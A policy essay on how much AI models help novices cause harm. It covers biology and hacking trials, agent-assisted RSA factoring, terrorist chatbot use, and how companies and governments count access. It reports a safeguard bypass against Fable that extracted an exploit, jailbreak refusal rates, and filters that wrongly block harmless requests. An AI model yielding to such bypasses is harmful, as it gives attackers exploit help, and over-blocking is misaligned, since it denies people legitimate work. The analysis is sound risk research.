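In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether better advice leads to better laboratory work. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stood in for making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

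Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Only nine people finished, which is too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The data are consistent with AI cutting the chance of finishing to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Across all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

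If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to complete each of the three core tasks, and these gains multiplied, 2.7 times as many people would finish all three. The estimate was only 1.3 times as many. AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the internet group managed without it. Another task required ordering exactly the right materials, and the AI models often named the wrong ones. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts such a small overall gain when one step is much harder than the others.

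| Who took part | Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 novices (Zhang and colleagues) | Biology problems on a computer | Baseline | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Non-experts (UK AISI) | Writing a workable protocol | Baseline | 4.7 times the odds |
| Biologists with doctorates (Anthropic) | Writing protocols | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 153 novices (Hong and colleagues) | Growing cells by hand | 55.3% | 68.8% |
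| The same 153 novices | All three core tasks by hand | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Participants in the AI group still named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Their opinion of how much AI had helped fell over the eight weeks, while people in the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Watching someone perform a technique may teach more than a written answer, which is roughly what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict.

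The trial may understate what AI can do for an attacker. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, points out that 40% of the AI group never sent a model a photograph, and that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. It adds that outsiders could take months to develop tools that make a model more useful. AI companies launched four new leading models while the trial was under way. But the participants were given a laboratory, while an attacker would have to find and pay for one and work in secret.

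UK AISI has since reported more worrying results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's conclusion from internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model. This need not contradict Hong and colleagues, since a few novices in their trial succeeded with AI and a few succeeded without it. To tell how much the model helped, we would need to know how many of AISI's novices would have succeeded without it.

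Most of the experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) whom researchers asked to predict the Active Site result expected AI to help more than it did. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The estimated risk rises much less than the uplift, presumably because novices with good technique would still have other steps to complete and are only one possible cause of an outbreak.

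### Attacking computers

The first large trial of whether AI helps people attack computers found only limited help. AI should help more with this than with making a biological virus, because writing a program takes no manual skill. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for UK AISI, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI. The challenges formed three complete attacks of increasing difficulty.

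Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically trained participants who finished by 5 points. Most differences were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first few questions of each attack, perhaps because AI taught them the basics or encouraged them to keep going. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, which slowed them down.

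In this trial, a person carried out the attack with a model's advice. Increasingly, people can hand the whole task to an *agent*, a model that plans and carries out many steps on its own. UK AISI found that the length of computer security tasks that models could complete alone had been doubling roughly every eight months. In 2025 it tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires an expert with more than ten years of experience. If an agent does everything, its user's lack of skill hardly matters. Trials from 2025 of novices assisted by models may therefore be weak evidence of what novices can do with the agents of late 2026.

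Two records in September 2026 show what AI agents can add to public software. Much of the internet has relied on RSA, an encryption method whose public keys each contain a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can find the two primes can read messages protected by the key or forge its owner's signature. Researchers measure their progress in finding such primes on a set of challenge numbers, and the record had been 829 bits since 2020.

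On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using the company's agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI companies use, and ran it on otherwise idle machines. Weis concluded that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of GPUs.

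A 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computing to factor as an 896-bit one, according to the standard formula for the running time of the best factoring method. That is a lot for one person, but not for an organisation with thousands of GPUs. A 2048-bit number, the usual size today, takes about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit one, so this approach doesn't threaten it.

For years, anyone with an internet connection could download factoring software, but hardly anyone could both adapt it to GPUs and get enough of them. The agents did much of the adapting but supplied no GPUs, so the number of people who could break a 1024-bit key has grown mainly among those who own many GPUs or can afford to rent them. Lu and Weis both worked for AI companies, so their records are weaker evidence of what a beginner could achieve. If someone publishes the adapted software, though, later users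 won't need an agent to write it.

Defenders can easily fix most of this problem by using longer keys. US government standards ruled out 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, but some old equipment still uses them. Switching to a longer key also doesn't protect messages that somebody recorded when a shorter key was in use.

People outside government might also exploit new abilities of this kind. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that governments carried out the recent major attacks with worms, programs that spread by themselves, because better security had made such attacks too difficult for most other people. If AI lowers the skill required, the paper predicts that many others will use worms too. Past government attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya would then be a poor guide to who carries out the next one.

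### Counting misuse against users

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. If even a small share of them were successfully using chatbots as weapons, the results would be hard to miss.

The disclosed cases are very few by comparison. In October 2025, OpenAI said that since February 2024 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. It had about 800 million weekly users then, or one disclosed network for every 20 million. Even if the number of disclosed networks had risen tenfold by September 2026, there would have been only one for every three million users.

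This ratio is a poor estimate of the misuse rate and is almost certainly too low. One reported case may be a network of hundreds of people. The company also detects only the misuse it looks for and publishes only some of what it finds. If 1,000 people misuse a chatbot in groups of ten, and the company catches a tenth of the groups and reports half of those, it will report five cases, or one for every 200 people who misused the chatbot.

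Some misuse also looks innocent. A request to translate an email or fix a piece of code may be part of a fraud without showing any sign of it. Developers can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers, so those users never appear in the count. The denominator, the number of users, may also be wrong. The German broadcaster DW reports that extremists sometimes share the cost of a ChatGPT subscription, so a company may count several of them as one user.

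The number of accounts that companies ban is also a poor measure of misuse. Companies ban accounts for spam and other minor abuse as well as for serious crimes, and one offender can open dozens of accounts. Bans may rise because misuse has increased, or just because the company has a better detector.

Individual cases are more informative than the totals. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. It also described a seller of ransomware who seemed unable to write the difficult parts of the program without Claude. The seller's case is direct evidence of uplift, because access to the model apparently gave him an ability he lacked. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used the same agent to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully.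 That group probably had skilled hackers already, so the agent mainly saved them labour.

The scientists Anthropic blocked in September 2026 also had training. Company disclosures can't show whether dangerous experts outnumber dangerous beginners, because an expert's requests may be easier to recognise as dangerous.

### How terrorists use AI

Terrorists have started using chatbots too, mostly to help with ordinary weapons. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In August 2026, for example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and said he may have used AI to plan it.

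A plotter's use of a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot made the plot more dangerous. Chatbots are so widely used that some plotters will use them for the same reasons as everyone else, just as earlier plotters used search engines. To measure how much a chatbot helped, researchers would need to know what the plotters could have done without AI, and they can rarely learn that from police files.

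The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group, in 57 sessions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions had used AI to help with weapons, plan attacks, avoid detection and review operations afterwards. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group began using AI years ago. ICCT adds that members used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful, and that jihadist groups train their regional branches in AI.

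Boko Haram was already killing large numbers of people, so AI improved an existing capability instead of creating one. The interviews can't establish how much AI improved it, because former members know what they asked a chatbot and whether they found the answer useful, but not how an attack would have gone without it. Still, the interviews are evidence against the idea that such groups will be slow to adopt AI. Researchers also believe that an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali has used AI to help modify drones, according to DW.

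Several analysts think AI's overall effect on terrorism will be gradual. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects it to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that many of the uses people fear remain hypothetical and that terrorists favour cheap, reliable tools over sophisticated ones. This fits Cronin's history, but chatbots are now cheap and simple to use too. A preference for simple tools therefore makes terrorists more likely to ask a chatbot about bombs, but less likely to use one to start a biological weapons programme.

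Help with planning is especially useful to people who attack on their own, because they have no experienced planner to consult. Broekaret and Clarke, who study terrorism, point out that al-Qaeda and Islamic State are highly decentralised and inspire many such people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes tests in which four popular chatbots turned information that "wasn't new" into workable attack plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

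These are reasons to expect AI to help with conventional attacks sooner and more often than with chemical or biological ones. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should therefore give conventional threats about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts.

Even a small improvement in attackers' ability to use common weapons could cause many deaths. Terrorist attacks with guns and explosives killed about 228,000 people between 1970 and 2019, while chemical attacks killed 284. If AI had made the gun and explosive attacks 10% deadlier, about 23,000 more people would have died, compared with about 2,600 more if it had made the chemical attacks ten times as deadly.

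Companies still have good reason to worry about biological weapons, because a single pandemic could kill more people than half a century of terrorism, and the record of past attacks can't show how likely that is. But a company that wants to reduce the harm its model does next year should probably spend more on safeguards against bombs and guns than one trying to prevent a catastrophe in the next decade.

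### Predictions that can fail

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Juelich and others, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major terrorist attack that uses AI. Harvard's Belfer Center published it in October 2026. It ends with nine predictions about how the first such attack by cyber, biological or chemical means may happen. These predictions are falsifiable, unlike a general warning that terrorists will one day use AI for a major attack, which can never be proved wrong because the attack could still be yet to come.

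The predictions are about how the attack happens, so a year without one wouldn't refute them. Another plot with a gun or an ordinary bomb wouldn't test them either, even if the plotter had used a chatbot throughout.

When such an attack happens, the attackers' background will be one of the most useful facts about it. If they are trained people who used AI to save time or fix mistakes, the number of people with relevant training will have been a better guide to the danger than the number with a chatbot. If they are beginners who completed a step that groups with far more money had failed to complete, AI will have turned access into ability. The number of people who can use a capable model would then matter much more than it has so far.

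## How access is counted in AI release decisions and law

Companies and governments already count people when they decide who may use an AI model, but they don't all count the same people. For a single model, they might count a few thousand people who can afford to run it themselves, millions who can rent it, or a few hundred organisations allowed to use it without its usual safeguards. A count that is useful for judging one kind of harm can be very misleading for another.

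### What it takes to run a published model

Someone who can download a model for free may still be unable to run it or get anything useful from it. Solaiman and colleagues divide access to an AI system into resourcing, technical usability and utility. *Resourcing* is whether someone can pay for the hardware, storage and electricity. *Technical usability* is whether they can operate the system, which depends on their skill and on aids such as a chat window. *Utility* is whether the system is useful to them once it runs, for example whether it works in their language or accepts images. This definition of access is broader than the one used for guns and chemicals because it includes ease of use.

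A change in any of these can affect misuse. Simple apps, for example, have let people with no technical skill, including children, use image models to make fake sexual images of others. Adding a language to a model makes it useful to attackers who speak that language, perhaps in countries where nobody pays much attention to misuse.

Resourcing is the easiest part to put a number on. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, a large model published by Meta, but very few people could run it at home. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running it took at least eight GPUs at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Running it at its original precision took 12 GPUs, or $300,000.

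The largest open models still need about as much hardware. Beam, which the company Reflection introduced in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At one byte per parameter, as in the cheaper Llama estimate, it takes up about 500 gigabytes and would need roughly the same eight GPUs. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about four GPUs, worth around $100,000 at 2025 prices. Smaller models are much easier to run. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote about using one with 27 billion parameters on a laptop.

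Most people who want a large model can rent one. In early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B cost $16 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), so a text as long as a novel cost less than $2. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that one attempt at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11, so the $46 usually paid for an incomplete attack.

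Counting the people who can afford the GPUs therefore leaves out nearly everyone who can use a large open model, but it gives a rough idea of who can use one without being monitored. A company that rents out a model can look for misuse and close accounts, which nobody can do when people run the model on their own machines.

### Ten thousand business users

European law counts a model's users directly. The EU AI Act puts extra duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents, on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can add others after considering seven criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of users, but most concern the model itself, including its size, training data and abilities.

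Under the last two criteria, the Commission must consider whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the European market and how many registered end-users it has. The Commission presumes a high impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but the annex sets no threshold for end-users.

Counting users is a sensible way to estimate how many people a faulty model could hurt. If 10,000 companies use the same model to check invoices, one flaw can cause the same mistake in all of them on the same day. The damage grows with the number of users because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to do harm.

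The count is a much weaker measure of misuse. It counts each registered business once, whether that business is a two-person shop or passes the model on to ten million customers. It misses people who download an unofficial copy of an open-weight model, because they don't register with anyone. A model used only by 50 skilled criminals would have almost no reach by this standard. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, which leaves room to designate a dangerous model that few people use.

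### Novices and experts

In their own safety rules, AI companies focus less on how many people use a model than on who gains an ability from it. The table summarises the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Threshold for known weapons | Threshold for new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
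| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | The model can replace one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds, in a well-funded team |

A model also crosses OpenAI's higher threshold if it can do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. If a model crosses the lower threshold, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. If it crosses the higher one, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

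These thresholds address the share of people who are able to do harm, which a count of users leaves out. They also cover both the many weak actors and the few strong ones in Sandberg and Nelson's model. If only a few hundred specialists can do some essential piece of work, most groups will never recruit one. An AI model that can replace a specialist removes that obstacle for every group that can use it.

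Both companies also compare their models, at least in part, with the technology available at a fixed date. OpenAI measures how much its models help novices relative to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. This keeps a long series of small increases from being missed, because the baseline doesn't rise with each new model.

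But the word "novices" doesn't specify how many people. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the lower threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If ten million people have the necessary background, that could be 1,000 newly able people or ten million. Neither company's threshold includes an estimate of how many of those people would want to attack anyone.

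OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, and don't mention a type of user. That makes sense for an agent that carries out the whole attack itself. The framework may soon change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

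### Weights that nobody can take back

If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add a filter, ban some users or withdraw the model. AISI explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. The number of people with access to an open-weight model can therefore grow but hardly ever shrink.

So it matters how soon open models catch up with closed ones. AISI tested models on 70 computer security tasks, from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that need a specialist with more than ten years of experience. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months,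 down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The estimate covers only cyberattacks, and the simulated networks had no human defenders. AISI also did not try very hard to get the best out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. AISI warned that open models might not keep up with the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later evaluated the open model Kimi K3 together and found that it was behind the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

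If the gap stays at four to seven months, restricting only closed models delays public access to each new capability by about that long. Restricting a closed model achieves little once an equally capable open one is on the internet. But developers keep making stronger closed models, so always restricting the newest ones could keep defenders about half a year ahead indefinitely. The restriction could also widen the gap if some open developers rely on training their models to imitate the answers of closed ones.

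Half a year is long enough for owners who patch their software promptly, but the many who leave known flaws unfixed would gain very little from it.

### Releasing a model to a chosen few

Anthropic tried to create such a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but gave only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

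The choice of partners also took into account how many people could benefit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies essential to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority because hundreds of millions of people depend on their work. One maintainer who fixes a widely used program can protect more people than thousands of users could by each securing their own computer.

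Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Counting organisations can understate how many people have access. If 200 employees at each of the 150 can use the model, 30,000 people have access.

Anthropic now sells two versions of its strongest model. Fable is for everyone and has safeguards that block risky work, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for vetted security teams and life scientists. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens, so permission limits access to it much more than price does. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so counting the people who can use its dangerous abilities would be much more useful than counting all its users.

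OpenAI did something similar with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the higher threshold for cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built a complete attack on a well-protected browser using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model.

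### The American order on foreign users

The US government restricted access to two AI models by location and nationality. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed the order, which covered even the company's foreign employees.

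Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so a rule about foreigners led it to shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back for users worldwide the next day.

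The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got Fable to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get elsewhere almost everything they lost when Fable was shut off.

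Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government never published its own evidence. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. That would be a reason to worry about what somebody might get out of Fable next, as well as what Amazon had already got. Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

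Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. A foreign intelligence service can find an American to open an account, while a hospital in Lyon that obeys the rules loses a tool for protecting patient records. The order may have made more sense as a way to keep the technology from rival states, but even then it treated allies the same as enemies.

The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the government probably relied on a 2018 law that lets officials tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. They had used this power fairly often for computer chips going to China, but never so broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the order stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model.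 The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

### Keeping weights and methods secret

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation.

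With these exemptions, the rule would have restrained companies that were already guarding their product but not people copying a published file, much like the old controls on encryption. It could still have made theft less likely by limiting how many countries held copies of the weights.

Companies can also withhold what a model has discovered. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of a common cipher. The attacks did not affect any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without giving criminals a system to attack.

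On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made the opposite choice. They said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Withholding the methods seems right here, because replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer than patching one program. But they may not stay secret for long. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third may be able to as well, and others now know that they exist. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard had a similar problem when he tried to persuade other physicists to keep quiet.

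### Publishing Beam

Beam's release, for example, looks reasonable if we consider only the risk it adds. Reflection reports that Beam performs about as well as larger models such as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. An attacker looking for a capable open model therefore gained little from Beam. To be confident of this, we would need to compare the two models on dangerous tasks, since models with similar general scores can differ a lot in one field.

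Beam may increase access more than ability. It needs a quarter to a third as much computing as many similar models, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make three or four times as many attempts. If those models were the only alternatives, the extra attempts could matter more than a small gain in skill.

Reflection also trained Beam to refuse harmful requests. In its tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and blocked 18.5% of harmless ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives what Anderljung and Hazell call the Targetedness Ratio, here about 4.8. At that ratio, the safeguards would do more good than harm if the harm from misuse of Beam were at least about a fifth of the benefit from legitimate use. But the test questions aren't a random sample of what people ask, and the refusals will mostly stop people who don't know how to remove them or won't make the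 effort.

### Objections to restricting access

The June order gives evidence to people who fear that access controls concentrate power. In one evening, the government made Anthropic withdraw a product that, by the company's account, was available to hundreds of millions of people. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. Companies also gain power when they decide which businesses get the best security tools first.

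A reasonable reply is that this is a reason to have better rules, not to have none. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Published criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal would make it harder to use a restriction as a punishment. They would do less to reduce the advantage that chosen companies get, although that advantage will be short-lived if open models are only months behind.

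Restrictions also hurt defenders and researchers. Open weights let a hospital use AI without sending patient data to anyone, and some safety research is impossible without open weights. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow legitimate security work at first. Solaiman and colleagues add that a company that chooses who gets access may overlook people whose contributions nobody foresaw.

Programmes for vetted users reduce this problem, and so does giving people a weaker model instead of nothing. When Fable blocks a request, for example, Anthropic passes it to an older model. These measures work well for a large company's security team, but they are less help to a volunteer who maintains an important program and has no employer to vouch for them.

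Some critics object to release restrictions on free speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason. Defense Distributed made a similar free speech argument for its gun files. The argument is harder to make for model weights, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an explanation of anything. A ban on publishing AI research would much more clearly restrict speech than a ban on publishing the weights of one dangerous model.

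Finally, governments could regulate uses rather than access. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer this unless the possible harm is very large. Fraud, hacking and murder are already crimes, and punishing them doesn't burden honest users. But punishment works badly against criminals in countries that protect them, and hardly at all against someone who expects to die in the attack.
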